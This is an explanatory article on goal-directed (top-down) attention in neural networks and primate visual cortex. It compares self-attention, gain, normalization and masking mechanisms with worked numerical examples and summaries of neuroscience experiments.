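# Top-down goal-directed attention in neural networks: how a goal signal boosts relevant inputs and suppresses distractors

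## What is goal-directed attention, and how does it differ from self-attention?

Goal-directed attention is the ability to process the same input differently depending on what is currently relevant. Psychologists also call it top-down attention and have studied it in people since the nineteenth century. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have built versions of it into artificial neural networks, programs that consist of many simple connected units and learn from examples. In these networks, a goal signal (a vector or pattern of activity that represents what is relevant) strengthens the response to some parts or features of the input and weakens the response to others.

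Luo, Roads and Love (2020), in *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, illustrate goal-directed attention with a search for car keys in a kitchen. The searcher favours small, metallic things, which makes the keys easier to find but also makes it easier to mistake a fork half covered by a chopping board for them. If the same person then looks for a cup on the same counter, handles and round rims matter instead, and the keys become a distractor, something present but irrelevant to the goal. Eye movements show such changes directly. Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, recounts a classic demonstration by Alfred Yarbus in which people viewed one painting under different instructions, such as estimating the ages of the figures or remembering their clothes, and their eyes took substantially different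 paths.

An ordinary image-recognition network has nothing of the kind. It gives the same photograph the same treatment every time.

### Units, layers and training

A unit in a neural network receives numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. Units are arranged in layers, the first of which receives the pixels of an image and the last of which produces a score for each possible category. If all connections run from earlier layers to later ones, the network is feedforward. A feedback connection carries activity from a later layer to an earlier one. With a still image, feedback can only take effect when the network processes the same image a second time, which is called a modulated pass.

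Most of the networks in this field are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter detects one feature, such as an edge at a certain angle, wherever it occurs. A feature map is the grid of units that detect the same feature at different places. Luo and colleagues used VGG-16, a convolutional network with about 138 million weights that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The fourth of its five convolutional blocks outputs 512 feature maps. A unit's tuning is how strongly it responds to each feature or category.

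The network learns its weights through gradient descent. It processes an example, and a loss function expresses the error in its output as a single number. The training program uses calculus to find whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce that number. It adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, then repeats the process with more examples. VGG-16 learned this way from about 1.3 million labelled photographs.

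A network's weights normally stay fixed after training, but its goal can change within seconds, as when a search moves from keys to cups. Retraining 138 million weights for each new goal would be impractical. Top-down attention leaves the learned weights alone and changes the activity that flows through them. The simplest way to do this is with a gain, a factor that multiplies a unit's response. A gain above 1 boosts the response, and a gain below 1 suppresses it.

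### Top-down and bottom-up attention

Bottom-up attention is selection driven by the input. *Cognitive functions of the posterior parietal cortex* gives the example of a shopper who uses top-down attention to search the produce for mango salad ingredients, until a ringing phone draws bottom-up attention and interrupts the search. *Unraveling Causal Mechanisms of Top-Down and Bottom-Up Visuospatial Attention* reports that people need around 300 milliseconds to deliberately direct attention to a place and can then hold it as long as the task requires, whereas the pull of a salient stimulus has risen by 120 milliseconds and typically fades within 300. The two also compete: in experiments that Lindsay (2020) reviews in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, people told to move their eyes to a target sometimes looked at a conspicuous distractor instead.

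Current goals and conspicuousness don't explain everything that draws attention. Stimuli that once brought a high reward draw more attention than equally conspicuous ones that brought a low reward, even when this works against the current goal. *Dichotomy, Trichotomy, or a Spectrum* describes a proposal to put such cases in a third category, selection history. In *"Top-down" Does Not Mean "Voluntary"*, Gaspelin and Luck (2018) objected that a related argument conflates those two terms. Cognitive psychologists typically apply "top-down" to any influence of context, learning or expectation, which would include selection history. *Terms of debate*, a set of consensus definitions, lists salience, goals, selection history and knowledge of the scene as separate influences on one priority map, which represents how strongly each location competes for attention.

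For artificial networks, only the narrow meaning, selection by a current goal, is much use. All the weights of a trained network come from past learning, so under the broad meaning every trained network would have top-down attention, including the one that processes the kitchen photograph the same way whatever anyone is looking for.

People can also attend to a place, a feature or an object. Lindsay calls attention to a place overt when the eyes move and covert when they stay still and only the processing changes. Attention to a feature, such as a colour, affects neurons that represent that feature across the whole visual field. Attention to an object spreads across its parts, and switching to a point outside the object impairs performance more than switching to an equally distant point within it.

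In a convolutional network, spatial attention multiplies all the feature maps at a given location by one factor. Feature attention instead multiplies an entire feature map by one factor. Searching for lost keys mainly calls for feature attention, because the searcher knows what the keys look like but not where they are.

### How self-attention works

Machine learning also uses the word "attention" for a different operation, called self-attention, which the transformer relies on. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this network design for translation, and it now underlies language models and vision transformers. The input is a sequence of tokens, each represented by a vector. Tokens are words, pieces of words or, in vision transformers, patches of an image.

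Self-attention updates every token in the light of the others. The network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of one token's query with the key of every token, which gives a score for each pair, and divides the scores by the square root of the key's length, dₖ, to keep them in a range where training works well. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The output for the token is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. For all tokens at once:

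Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

If a patch shows the bowl of a spoon, its query might score 2 against the key of the spoon's handle, 1 against a fork's and 0 against a wooden board's. Softmax raises e to each score and divides by the total, which gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. About two thirds of the output then comes from the handle's value. Each transformer layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had eight heads per layer.

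### Is self-attention stimulus-driven?

Luo and colleagues classify self-attention as bottom-up attention because its weights depend only on the current input. In a vision transformer that receives only the kitchen photograph, the queries and keys both come from that photograph, so the attention weights are the same whether someone is looking for the cup or the keys. Lindsay likewise finds no obvious top-down component in self-attention and suggests that its closest psychological counterpart is priming, as when reading "hospital" speeds up recognition of "doctor".

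In *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*, Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023) argue that self-attention groups tokens by similarity, because a dot product measures how alike two vectors are and each layer pulls a token towards the tokens it resembles. Vision transformers have no feedback connections, so any attention in them could only be bottom-up, and Mehrani and Tsotsos tested for that too. In images where one item differed from all the rest, which people notice almost at once, the attention modules generally gave more weight to the distractors or the background than to the odd item.

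The claim that self-attention groups similar tokens needs some qualification. Queries and keys come from different learned matrices, so a high score need not mean that two tokens look alike. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, found a preference for similar tokens in the early layers of many vision transformers, and they point out that attending to dissimilar tokens can supply context. Grouping may also be part of attention itself. *Self-supervised transformers predict dynamics of object-based attention in humans* treats it as a plausible mechanism for the way attention spreads over an object. Even so, self-attention has no input for a goal if its tokens are only image patches.

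The formula also allows something other than the image to help produce the queries. The original transformer already drew its queries from a separate source in one of its three uses of attention, which Vaswani and colleagues call encoder-decoder attention. There, the queries come from the decoder, which writes the translation, while the keys and values come from the encoded source sentence. The words written so far therefore affect how much weight each source word gets next. In a current language model, the instruction and the material share one sequence, so the words "find the fruit" can shape the queries of every token after them.

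In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Llama-70B a list of items followed by a question. They found attention heads in the middle layers that concentrated on whichever item fitted the question. They then saved the query vectors from a prompt that asked for a fruit and substituted them into a prompt with a different list and a different question, such as one asking for a vehicle. Attention moved to the fruit in the new list. When they made the substitution in 79 heads, under 2% of the total, the model picked the item that fitted the first prompt's question in 86% of cases. These query vectors very nearly meet the definition of a goal signal, which is a pattern of activity that represents what is relevant and works on a new input. Zhang reports a matching change in behaviour in two vision-language models, which chose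 different points in the same photograph when told to search for an object than when told to remember the scene.

So "stimulus-driven" fairly describes a vision transformer that receives only an image, but it is too strong for self-attention in general.

### Where the goal comes from

Luo and colleagues could answer that an instruction in the prompt is simply more stimulus, because they require a goal signal to originate outside the system and be independent of the input. Whether that requirement is reasonable depends on the distinction between a goal that comes from outside the network, feedback from the network's own higher layers, and a goal fed in alongside the input. Discussions of top-down attention often don't clearly separate these three.

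In Luo and colleagues' model, the goal comes from outside the network. They give the example of a person who looks for keys because they want to be on time for a meeting, a wish that does not arise in the visual system. Their network accordingly has one set of gains for each target category, and the set for "tabby cat" is the same for every input image. The experimenter picks the category, so the model does not explain how a system would form a goal by itself. *From generative AI to the brain* (2025) describes the same gap in neuroscience, where researchers study the effects of attention signals separately from the processes that generate them.

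Feedback from higher layers does not have to involve a goal. Lindsay describes a 2014 network by Stollenga and colleagues whose task is always to name the object in an image. It processes the image once, uses the resulting activity to reweight its own feature maps, and repeats this several times before answering. *A recurrent vision transformer shows signatures of primate visual attention* (2025) likewise describes a network that computes self-attention from the image and feedback from its internal memory. Lindsay suggests that the contrast with cued attention may be only superficial, since brains constantly decide where to attend without an explicit cue, but the difference matters for the kitchen problem. Feedback computed from the photograph alone will select the same things whether the target is the keys or the cup. It becomes goal-directed only if it also carries something that can vary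 while the photograph stays the same, such as a remembered cue.

A goal fed in alongside the input arrives as tokens among other tokens, so the network must have learned which tokens set the task and which are the material to work on. A token in a language model can draw only on the tokens before it. A question placed after a list can therefore change which items the model selects but not how it encodes them, whereas a question placed before the list can change the encoding itself. When Sen Sharma and colleagues put the question first, transplanting the attention queries had almost no effect, because the model had mostly marked each item as a match or not while reading it.

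A network can also behave differently under two goals without any goal signal. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) treats a captioning model's image encoder as bottom-up and its text decoder as top-down, and compares attention across two captioning tasks. But each task has its own trained version of the model, so the difference between the goals lies in the weights, and no signal switches a single network from one task to the other.

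### Hits, false alarms and d′

Counting successes is a poor test of attention because it misses errors such as mistaking a fork for the keys. A hit is a report that the target is present when it is, and a false alarm is a report that the target is present when it is not. An observer who always says "yes" scores 100% hits without distinguishing between the two cases. A goal signal that boosts key-like features could push a network partway toward always saying "yes". Luo and colleagues found that hits and false alarms rose together as they strengthened attention.

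Signal detection theory separates the two effects. It assumes that each case produces some amount of internal evidence for the target, that this amount varies from case to case along a bell curve, and that the curve for target-present cases lies higher than the curve for target-absent ones. The observer says "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold, the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. Bias is a general readiness to say yes or no, whether or not the target is there. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a study of how mental imagery affects detection, gives the usual formulas for sensitivity and for the criterion, c:

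d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −0.5 × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Half the curve lies below its middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation up, so z(84%) is about 1. Similarly, z(69%) is about 0.5 and z(31%) is about −0.5. A negative c means a leaning towards "yes". z is infinite for rates of exactly 0% or 100%, so researchers commonly adjust the counts slightly.

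Suppose a network detects keys with 69% hits and 31% false alarms, and a goal signal then raises its hits to 84%. What the signal has achieved depends on the false alarms:

| Case | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the goal signal | 69% | 31% | 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.0 | 0 |
| With it, if false alarms rise | 84% | 50% | 1.0 − 0 = 1.0 | −0.5 |
| With it, if false alarms hold steady | 84% | 31% | 1.0 − (−0.5) = 1.5 | −0.25 |

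If false alarms rise from 31% to 50%, only the network's bias has changed, and it distinguishes kitchens with keys from kitchens without them no better than before. With equal numbers of both kinds of kitchen, its overall accuracy falls from 69% to 67%. If false alarms stay at 31%, sensitivity rises by half and accuracy reaches about 76%, although some of the gain in hits still comes from a shift in bias toward answering yes.

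## How does attention change the activity of neurons in the brain?

When a person or a monkey attends to something, neurons that represent it typically fire faster, and neurons that represent distractors often fire more slowly. Most of the evidence comes from macaque monkeys. Researchers record from single neurons with a fine electrode while the monkey performs a task it has learned. Three models, from 1995, 1999 and 2009, account for these recordings. The idea of a gain in artificial networks comes from these models, as do rules for setting it. The models make different predictions about a neuron that responds most strongly to the distractor.

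### Biased competition

A neuron signals with brief electrical pulses, and its firing rate is the number of pulses per second. Its receptive field is the part of the visual field in which a stimulus can make it fire. Signals from the eyes first reach the cortex in V1, the primary visual cortex. The object-recognition pathway then runs through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, and receptive fields grow along the way. Their widths are measured in degrees of visual angle, and a thumb at arm's length covers about 2 degrees. *Neural Mechanisms of Selective Visual Attention* (Desimone and Duncan, 1995) gives typical widths near the centre of gaze of 0.2 degrees in V1, 3 degrees in V4 and 25 degrees in the inferior temporal cortex.

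A receptive field 25 degrees wide usually contains several objects, which makes the neuron's response ambiguous. A colour-sensitive neuron might fire equally for one red object and for two yellow ones. Desimone and Duncan argue that objects therefore compete to determine each neuron's response, and that attention is whatever biases this competition. Conspicuous objects have an advantage. The current goal also gives relevant objects an advantage through an attentional template, a short-term memory of what the task requires, such as a location, colour or shape.

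On this account, a neuron that prefers the distractor should fire less when the animal attends to the target, but only if both stimuli are in its receptive field. Moran and Desimone had found this pattern in V4 in 1985. When both stimuli were inside the field, the neuron's response depended mainly on the attended one, as if the field had shrunk around it. Attention made no difference when one stimulus was outside the field, or in V1, where the receptive fields were too small to hold both.

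In 1993, however, Motter found attention effects in V1, V2 and V4 with only one stimulus inside the receptive field, and a cue to the target's location lowered responses to the target almost as often as it raised them. Desimone and Duncan suggest that Motter's displays created more competition because they contained many distractors. That may be right, but their theory would then have to cover competition between stimuli that do not share a receptive field.

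Chelazzi and colleagues (1993) tested goals that specify an object rather than a place. A monkey saw a picture, remembered it through a delay and then had to look at the matching picture in a pair. Each neuron studied in the inferior temporal cortex responded strongly to one picture of the pair and weakly to the other. At first the neurons fired for their preferred picture whether or not it was the target. Within 200 milliseconds, this response dropped if the monkey was about to look at the other picture. Neurons that preferred the remembered picture had also fired faster during the delay. Desimone and Duncan propose that this delay activity is the attentional template.

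### Feature similarity gain

In 1999 Treue and Martinez-Trujillo proposed that attention multiplies a neuron's response by a factor that depends on how closely the neuron's preferred feature resembles the attended one. The stimulus in the receptive field does not affect this factor. Attention should therefore boost the response of a neuron that prefers the distractor if the distractor resembles the target, and suppress it if the two are very different, even when the two stimuli are on opposite sides of the visual field.

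Martinez-Trujillo and Treue (2004), in *Feature-Based Attention Increases the Selectivity of Population Responses in Primate Visual Cortex*, recorded from 135 neurons in area MT, where neurons prefer particular directions of motion. The monkey ignored a pattern of moving dots in the neuron's receptive field and attended to a second pattern on the other side. When the monkey attended to the neuron's preferred direction instead of its least preferred one, the neuron responded 12% or 13% more strongly to the ignored dots, whether those dots moved in the preferred or the least preferred direction.

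In the experiment, when the ignored dots moved in the neuron's least preferred direction, attending to that same direction lowered the neuron's response by 13% compared with attending to the opposite direction. This result counts against a rival hypothesis, that neurons respond more whenever the ignored stimulus matches the attended one.

In a second experiment the two patterns always moved in the same direction, and the neutral comparison was a task at the centre of gaze. For one neuron, a straight line described the gain well:

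gain = 1.45 − 0.0054 × angle

The angle, in degrees, is the difference between the attended direction and the neuron's preferred direction. The gain is 1.45 when the two directions match, 0.96 when they are at right angles and 0.48 when they are opposite. This neuron was an extreme case, in which attention more than doubled selectivity (the ratio of the responses to the preferred and opposite directions), compared with an increase of about 20% across the sample.

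Attention can give the strongest boost to neurons tuned slightly away from the target. Kozyrev, Daliri and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic deployment of feature-based attentional gain in primate visual cortex*, placed a target and a distractor in the same MT receptive field, moving in directions 120 degrees apart. Attention to the target raised activity representing its direction and lowered activity representing the distractor's. The boost was strongest in neurons tuned to one side of the target direction. When a target and a distractor are similar, neurons tuned slightly away from the target can distinguish them better because their firing changes more steeply with direction.

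### Normalization

Reynolds and Heeger (2009), in *The Normalization Model of Attention*, combine a gain with competition. In their model, attention first multiplies the input to each neuron. The model then divides the result by the pooled activity of a larger group of neurons, a step called normalization:

R = (A × E) / (S + σ)

R is the neuron's firing rate. E is its stimulus drive, the response the stimulus would produce without attention or suppression, and A is the gain from attention. S pools A × E across neurons with a wide range of positions and preferred features. The constant σ determines how strong a stimulus must be to produce a substantial response. The full model also has a threshold below which a neuron does not fire.

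Suppose the target drives one neuron with a strength of 2, a distractor drives another with a strength of 6, and σ is 1. For simplicity, S is the plain sum of the drives. Reynolds and Heeger use a weighted average, which changes the numbers but not the pattern.

| Stimuli and gain on the target | Drives after gain | S + σ | Target neuron | Distractor neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target alone, gain 1 | 2 and 0 | 3 | 0.67 | 0 |
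| Target alone, gain 3 | 6 and 0 | 7 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Both, gain 1 | 2 and 6 | 9 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Both, gain 3 | 6 and 6 | 13 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Both, gain 9 | 18 and 6 | 25 | 0.72 | 0.24 |

Applying a gain of 3 to the target's drive lowers the distractor neuron's response from 0.67 to 0.46, because the larger drive increases the divisor for both neurons. The model therefore predicts that a neuron that prefers the distractor will fire less whenever its divisor includes the boosted activity, even if its own gain stays at 1.

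In the table, attention also has a larger effect when a distractor competes with the target. A gain of 3 raises the target neuron's response by 29% when the target is alone and more than doubles it when the distractor is present.

The same formula can reconcile experiments that had seemed to conflict. Some V4 recordings had shown that attention mainly helps with faint stimuli, but others had found an effect of about 80% at low contrast that was still about 20% at high contrast. If attention covers a wide area around a small stimulus, it multiplies everything that drives the neuron by the same gain, g. For a stimulus of contrast c, the response is then

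g × c / (g × c + σ) = c / (c + σ/g)

which is the response that g times the contrast would have produced without attention. With σ at 1 and a gain of 3, the response to a contrast of 0.1 rises from 0.09 to 0.23, but the response to a contrast of 10 only rises from 0.91 to 0.97. If the stimulus is large and attention covers only part of it, the unattended part stays in the divisor without a boost. The attended part then keeps its advantage even at high contrast. The experiment with the larger effect at high contrast did use larger stimuli. However, Reynolds and Heeger adjusted the settings by hand until the curves looked similar, so they showed that the model can produce both results, not that it had to.

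*Behavioral engagement facilitates auditory neuron responses beyond their receptive fields* (2026) adapts the normalization formula to neurons that respond to sound.

### Size, spread and timing of the effects

Attention has a modest effect on single neurons unless stimuli compete. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of experiments that stimulate visual cortex electrically, reports that V4 responses increase by around 20% when a monkey attends to a preferred stimulus in the receptive field. The average increase is similar in MT and about 40% in MST, the next area along the motion pathway. When two stimuli share a receptive field, shifting attention from the non-preferred one to the preferred one raises responses by about 70% in MT and 100% in MST.

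Attention has larger effects further along the visual pathway, partly because receptive fields there are larger. In the inferior temporal cortex, a target and a distractor usually fall within the same receptive field. In V1 they rarely do, so there is little competition for attention to bias.

Brain imaging in people, like the MT recordings, shows that the effect of attention spreads across the visual field. An ignored pattern evokes a stronger response if it has the same colour or direction of motion as a pattern the person is attending to elsewhere.

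*fMRI Evidence for Objects as the Units of Attentional Selection* (O'Craven, Downing and Kanwisher, 1999) showed that attending to one property of an object also strengthened the brain's response to its other properties. Participants saw a transparent face over a house in the same place, with one moving and the other still. They attended to the face, the house or the motion while a scanner measured activity in brain areas specialised for each. When they attended to the motion of a moving face, activity also rose in the face area compared with the house area, although the face was irrelevant to the task. Attention to a location or a single feature cannot explain this result.

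Attention effects tend to appear in later areas first and in V1 last, the reverse of the order in which visual signals arrive. The Selective Tuning model, which Rothenstein and Tsotsos (2014) describe in *Attentional Modulation and Selection*, offers an explanation. Signals first travel up through the model's layers, and a competition at the top selects the strongest response, taking any task guidance into account. The model then traces that response back to the inputs that produced it, one layer at a time, and inhibits competing inputs on the way down, so the lowest layers change last. This order is plausible even without the details of the model, since the relevance of an edge or a colour can depend on the object it belongs to, which the brain has to analyse first.

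*Distinct feedforward and feedback pathways for cell-type specific attention effects* (2024) reports that attention raised firing earliest and most strongly in the superficial layers of V4. The layer that receives input from earlier visual areas showed no significant increase at first, which also suggests that the effect does not simply travel up from V1.

### The source of the signal

One likely source of attention's effects on neurons is the frontal eye field, an area of frontal cortex that helps control eye movements. *Playing the electric light orchestra* describes an experiment in which Moore and Armstrong stimulated this area in monkeys with a current too weak to move the eyes. If the stimulated site and a neuron in visual area V4 represented the same place, the neuron responded more strongly to its preferred stimulus, much as it does with attention. If they represented different places,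 its response fell. Stimulation also made the monkeys better at noticing when a target in the matching place dimmed. The experiment shows that activity in the frontal eye field can produce effects like those of attention, but it doesn't show that attention normally depends on that activity.

Mendoza-Halliday, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociable neuronal substrates of visual feature attention and working memory*, inactivated part of the lateral prefrontal cortex. This reduced the effects of attention on neurons and impaired the monkeys' performance when they had to attend to a feature, but not when they only had to remember one. It barely changed the neural signals for memory. Most neurons carried either a memory signal or an attention signal, but not both. If the attentional template is a memory, as Desimone and Duncan proposed, turning it into a bias seems to require neurons other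 than those that hold it.

Signals from frontal areas could reach early visual cortex through feedback connections, which outnumber feedforward ones but generally have weaker effects. Debes and Dragoi (2023), in *Suppressing feedback signals to visual cortex abolishes attentional modulation*, tested one such route, from V4 to V1. They used viruses to target the feedback fibres, then inactivated their endings in V1 while monkeys performed a spatial attention task. This left V1's local connections and feedforward input working.

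Without the feedback, the gain of individual V1 neurons fell, and their combined activity represented the stimuli less accurately. The change was mainly in the superficial layers and then spread forward to V4. Most feedback connections end in the superficial layers, according to Debes's thesis, *The Functional Role of Anatomical Feedback Connections in Visual Attention*. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between attention and firing rates, because the effect of attention disappeared when the researchers removed the feedback.

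The link between attentional modulation and behaviour is weaker. Lindsay, who wrote the 2020 review of attention research, asked Debes in March 2023 how so much of this modulation could disappear without affecting behaviour. Other brain areas may have compensated, or the monkeys may not have needed the extra gain in V1 for this task.

### Feedback and central vision

V1 receives denser feedback for the centre of the visual field than for the periphery. Zhaoping (2026), in *Vision as looking and seeing through a bottleneck*, argues that peripheral vision mainly selects where to look next, while central vision recognises what is there. Only a small fraction of the information in V1 passes to later areas, so those areas send feedback to obtain more detail, mostly about the centre of gaze. Studies that traced connections back from V1 in marmoset monkeys support this, finding that feedback from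 the object-recognition pathway is about ten times denser per unit of V1's surface for central locations than for peripheral ones.

Zhaoping (2026), in *The dominance of feedback mechanisms for perception in the central visual field*, used an illusion to test the role of feedback in vision. A black dot and a white dot that form a tilted pair on a grey background can appear to tilt at right angles to their true direction. People normally see this illusion only in peripheral vision. A V1 neuron can respond identically to this pair and to a pair of same-coloured dots tilted at right angles to it, so its response alone is misleading. Feedback could correct the error by using the responses of other V1 neurons, which respond only to same-coloured pairs.

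In the experiment, dot pairs appeared at the centre of gaze for 10 to 100 milliseconds before another pattern replaced them. If the new pattern appears soon enough, V1 neurons are already responding to it when feedback arrives. Observers saw the illusion in central vision when the dots were visible for about 20 milliseconds or less. In Zhaoping's model, feedforward signals account for most of what people perceive at these short durations, and feedback dominates beyond 30 milliseconds. In 2025, the same method had made a second illusion, of reversed depth, visible in central vision. The method disrupts feedback only indirectly, so the exact times depend on the model.

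The brain uses this feedback to check what an object is, and the feedback doesn't have to carry information about a goal. If attention signals took the same route, a goal would change V1 activity mostly around the centre of gaze. Top-down signals can't all be concentrated there in every brain area, because attending to a direction of motion on one side of the visual field changes the responses of MT neurons with receptive fields on the other side.

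### Does the brain suppress distractors separately?

In the normalization model, attention weakens responses to distractors only through competition with the boosted target, whereas in Selective Tuning attention acts entirely through inhibition and never boosts the target. The two models are hard to tell apart when a target and a distractor appear together. In the example above, a gain of 3 on the target made both responses 0.46. Cutting the distractor's drive to a third instead leaves two drives of 2 and a divisor of 5, so both responses are 0.40.

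The effects of boosting the target and directly suppressing the distractor differ more clearly when the distractor appears alone while the animal looks for an absent target. A gain of 3 on a target drive of zero has no effect, so the distractor neuron still responds at 6/7, or 0.86. Directly suppressing the distractor's drive to a third would lower its response to 2/3, or 0.67. Real experiments are less clear-cut because attention can raise a neuron's firing even before a stimulus appears, which could add to the divisor.

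Several findings favour competition alone as the explanation. Moran and Desimone's attention effect disappeared when the target and distractor no longer shared a receptive field, which a general suppression of distractors would not explain. In *A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses*, Lee and Maunsell (2009) built a model in which attention acts only through normalization, and it accounted well for the responses of individual neurons. Normalization can also explain the observation in *Attention operates uniformly throughout the classical receptive field and the surround* that attending to a non-preferred stimulus can either raise or lower a neuron's activity, depending on how the stimuli are arranged.

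In the MT recordings, attending to the direction opposite to a neuron's preference lowered its response below the neutral level. This seems to favour direct suppression, but Reynolds and Heeger reproduced the effect with gains that never fell below 1. In their simulation, attention boosted neurons that preferred the attended direction, and normalization then reduced the responses of the others. They allow for gains below 1 but consider them unnecessary, and *Are neuronal mechanisms of attention universal* (2024) points out that suppression in their model comes only from amplification of other neurons.

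Competition is enough to explain most of the single-neuron results, but probably not the suppression of features close to the attended one. Some experiments have found this suppression, and Selective Tuning predicts it. Feature similarity gain predicts the opposite, a boost that shrinks gradually as features become less similar to the attended one. Competition through a broad normalization pool would reduce responses to near and distant features by about the same proportion.

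In *Top-down feedback controls spatial summation and response amplitude in primate visual cortex*, Nurminen, Merlin and colleagues (2018) silenced feedback from V2 to V1. V1 neurons then responded less to stimuli within their receptive fields and more to stimuli that extended just beyond them. The feedback had been strengthening the first kind of response and restraining the second, which suggests that a single pathway can support both boosting and suppression.

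In hearing, how far the brain processes a distractor before suppressing it also matters. Barchet and Hartwigsen played two spoken sentences at once to 43 people, who had to follow one of them, and recorded their brains' electrical activity. Bernstein Network's *Focusing on one voice requires both listening and ignoring* (2025) reports that people understood the target less well when their brain activity tracked the ignored voice's words, and tended to do better when it tracked only that voice's sounds. These results are correlations, but they suggest that some processing of a distractor helps the brain separate it from the target.

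## By what operations can a goal change what a network computes?

A goal signal can multiply a unit's activity, add to it, or do both. It can apply the same change to every unit in a feature map or vary the change across locations in the image. These choices largely determine whether a network finds a weak target and whether it also starts to find targets that aren't there.

Suppose a network has to report whether there are keys on a kitchen counter. One unit responds to the keys' metallic shine with an activity of 2, and another responds to the bright red of a cup, the distractor, with an activity of 6. The network reports keys if the first activity is higher. Without a goal signal, it compares 2 with 6 and misses the keys. Real networks have thousands of units and use a trained classifier instead of this comparison, but the arithmetic at each unit is the same.

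### Multiplying and adding

The feature similarity gain model describes neurons in monkeys. Lindsay and Miller (2018), in *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance in a large-scale visual system model*, turned it into a formula for VGG-16:

activity = (1 + k × f) × [I]₊

Here, I is the input the unit receives from the layer below, and the brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero. The tuning value f expresses how much more (or less) the unit's feature map responds to the wanted category than to the average one, and k is the strength of attention. Performance peaked at a strength of roughly 0.75 when attention acted on later layers. At that strength, a feature map with a tuning value of 0.38, the average magnitude, gets a gain of about 1.29, and one with a value of −0.38 gets about 0.72.

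In Lindsay and Miller's additive version, the goal instead contributes a fixed amount before negative values become zero:

activity = [I + μ × k × f]₊

Here μ is the average activity in the layer. The two operations have different effects on the search for keys:

| Operation | Keys present | Keys absent |
|---|---|---|
| No goal signal | 2 against 6: miss | 0 against 6: correct "no" |
| Gains of 2 on shine and 0.5 on red | 4 against 3: hit | 0 against 3: correct "no" |
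| Adding 7 to shine | 9 against 6: hit | 7 against 6: false alarm |

Adding 5 instead of 7 would give the right answer both times, with 7 against 6 when the keys are there and 5 against 6 when they aren't. But with a paler cup that lowers the distractor's activity to 3, a counter without keys would give 5 against 3, another false alarm. The added amount has to stay below the distractor's activity, but that activity varies from image to image, and a goal signal fixed in advance can't adjust to it. A gain leaves a silent unit silent, whatever the distractor's activity.

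Gain has weaknesses too. Few units are ever completely inactive, so a gain of 2 also doubles stray activity. The change may be too small to affect which input wins the competition. For example, halving a distractor's response of 10 leaves it at 5, still above the target's 4. A positive gain also can't activate a unit whose input is below zero. If dim light lowers the input from the keys to −3, the output stays at 0 under any positive gain, whereas adding 7 to the input raises the output to 4.

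Lindsay and Miller compared multiplying with adding, each with and without suppression of the feature maps that respond less than average to the target. They tested the network on composite images, either two photographs overlaid or four in a grid. Multiplying with both boosting and suppression generally worked best. *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures of human selective listening* (2025) presents a model of hearing that also uses multiplication, but with gains optimised for performance on the task.

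A goal that enters a network as extra input acts by addition, at least at first. *Feature-wise transformations* (2018), a survey of ways to process one input in the context of another, shows why. If a layer receives an image vector x and a goal vector z side by side, it computes

W₁x + W₂z

where W₁ and W₂ are the weights for the two parts. The second term doesn't depend on the image, so it is simply an added bias. It can still lead to selection further on, for instance if a strongly negative bias pushes a unit below zero and shuts it off. According to the survey, multiplication naturally detects matches, because two numbers that agree in sign give a larger product than two that disagree. Addition is better suited to checking whether a feature is present in either of two inputs. A search for keys needs a match, since the keys have to be both wanted and there.

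### Masks between 0 and 1

A mask is a gain that can't exceed 1, so it can weaken an activity but not strengthen it. Networks usually produce the mask with the sigmoid function, σ(b) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵇ), which turns any number b into a value between 0 and 1. A value near 1 leaves the activity almost unchanged.

In the kitchen example, a mask of 1 on shine and 0.25 on red gives the keys an activity of 2 and the distractor 1.5. The ratio is the same as with gains of 2 and 0.5, but those gains give the keys an activity of 4. If a unit in the next layer needs an input above 3 to respond, it responds to the keys with the gains but not with the mask. Normalization would partly compensate for the lower activity under the mask.

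In *ExGate*, Son and Mishra (2018) used masks to switch a single network between two tasks. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and then froze its weights. They trained one set of masks on vehicles and another on animals, 768 numbers in all. With the right set switched on, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 50.0%, and the share of answers in the right category, animal or vehicle, from 83.0% to 98.2%.

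However, Son and Mishra took the category from the correct label. If a picture is known to show a vehicle, removing the animals from the network's possible answers would bring the second figure to 100% without changing how the network processes the picture. Narrowing the possible answers could also explain some of the rise in accuracy.

ExGate applies the same masks to every vehicle picture. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Look and Think Twice*, had instead computed new masks for each image, with a gate z on every unit in the layers they modulated. All gates start open, at 1. After the network has processed the image, a backward calculation like the one used in training finds how the score s of the wanted category would change with each gate. The gates then move:

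new z = z + α × (∂s/∂z − λ)

Here ∂s/∂z is the rate at which the score rises as the gate opens, α is the step size, and λ is a fixed penalty for open gates. Gate values below 0 or above 1 are set to the nearest limit. A gate therefore closes if its unit contributes less to the wanted category's score than the penalty. The procedure runs for 10 to 50 rounds.

A gate can't boost its own unit, but closing gates on units that count against the wanted category can raise that category's score. Suppose the score for keys is shine minus red. If shine is 2 and red is 6, closing the gate on red raises the score from −4 to 2. If there are no keys on the counter and shine is 0, the same step still raises the score, from −6 to 0.

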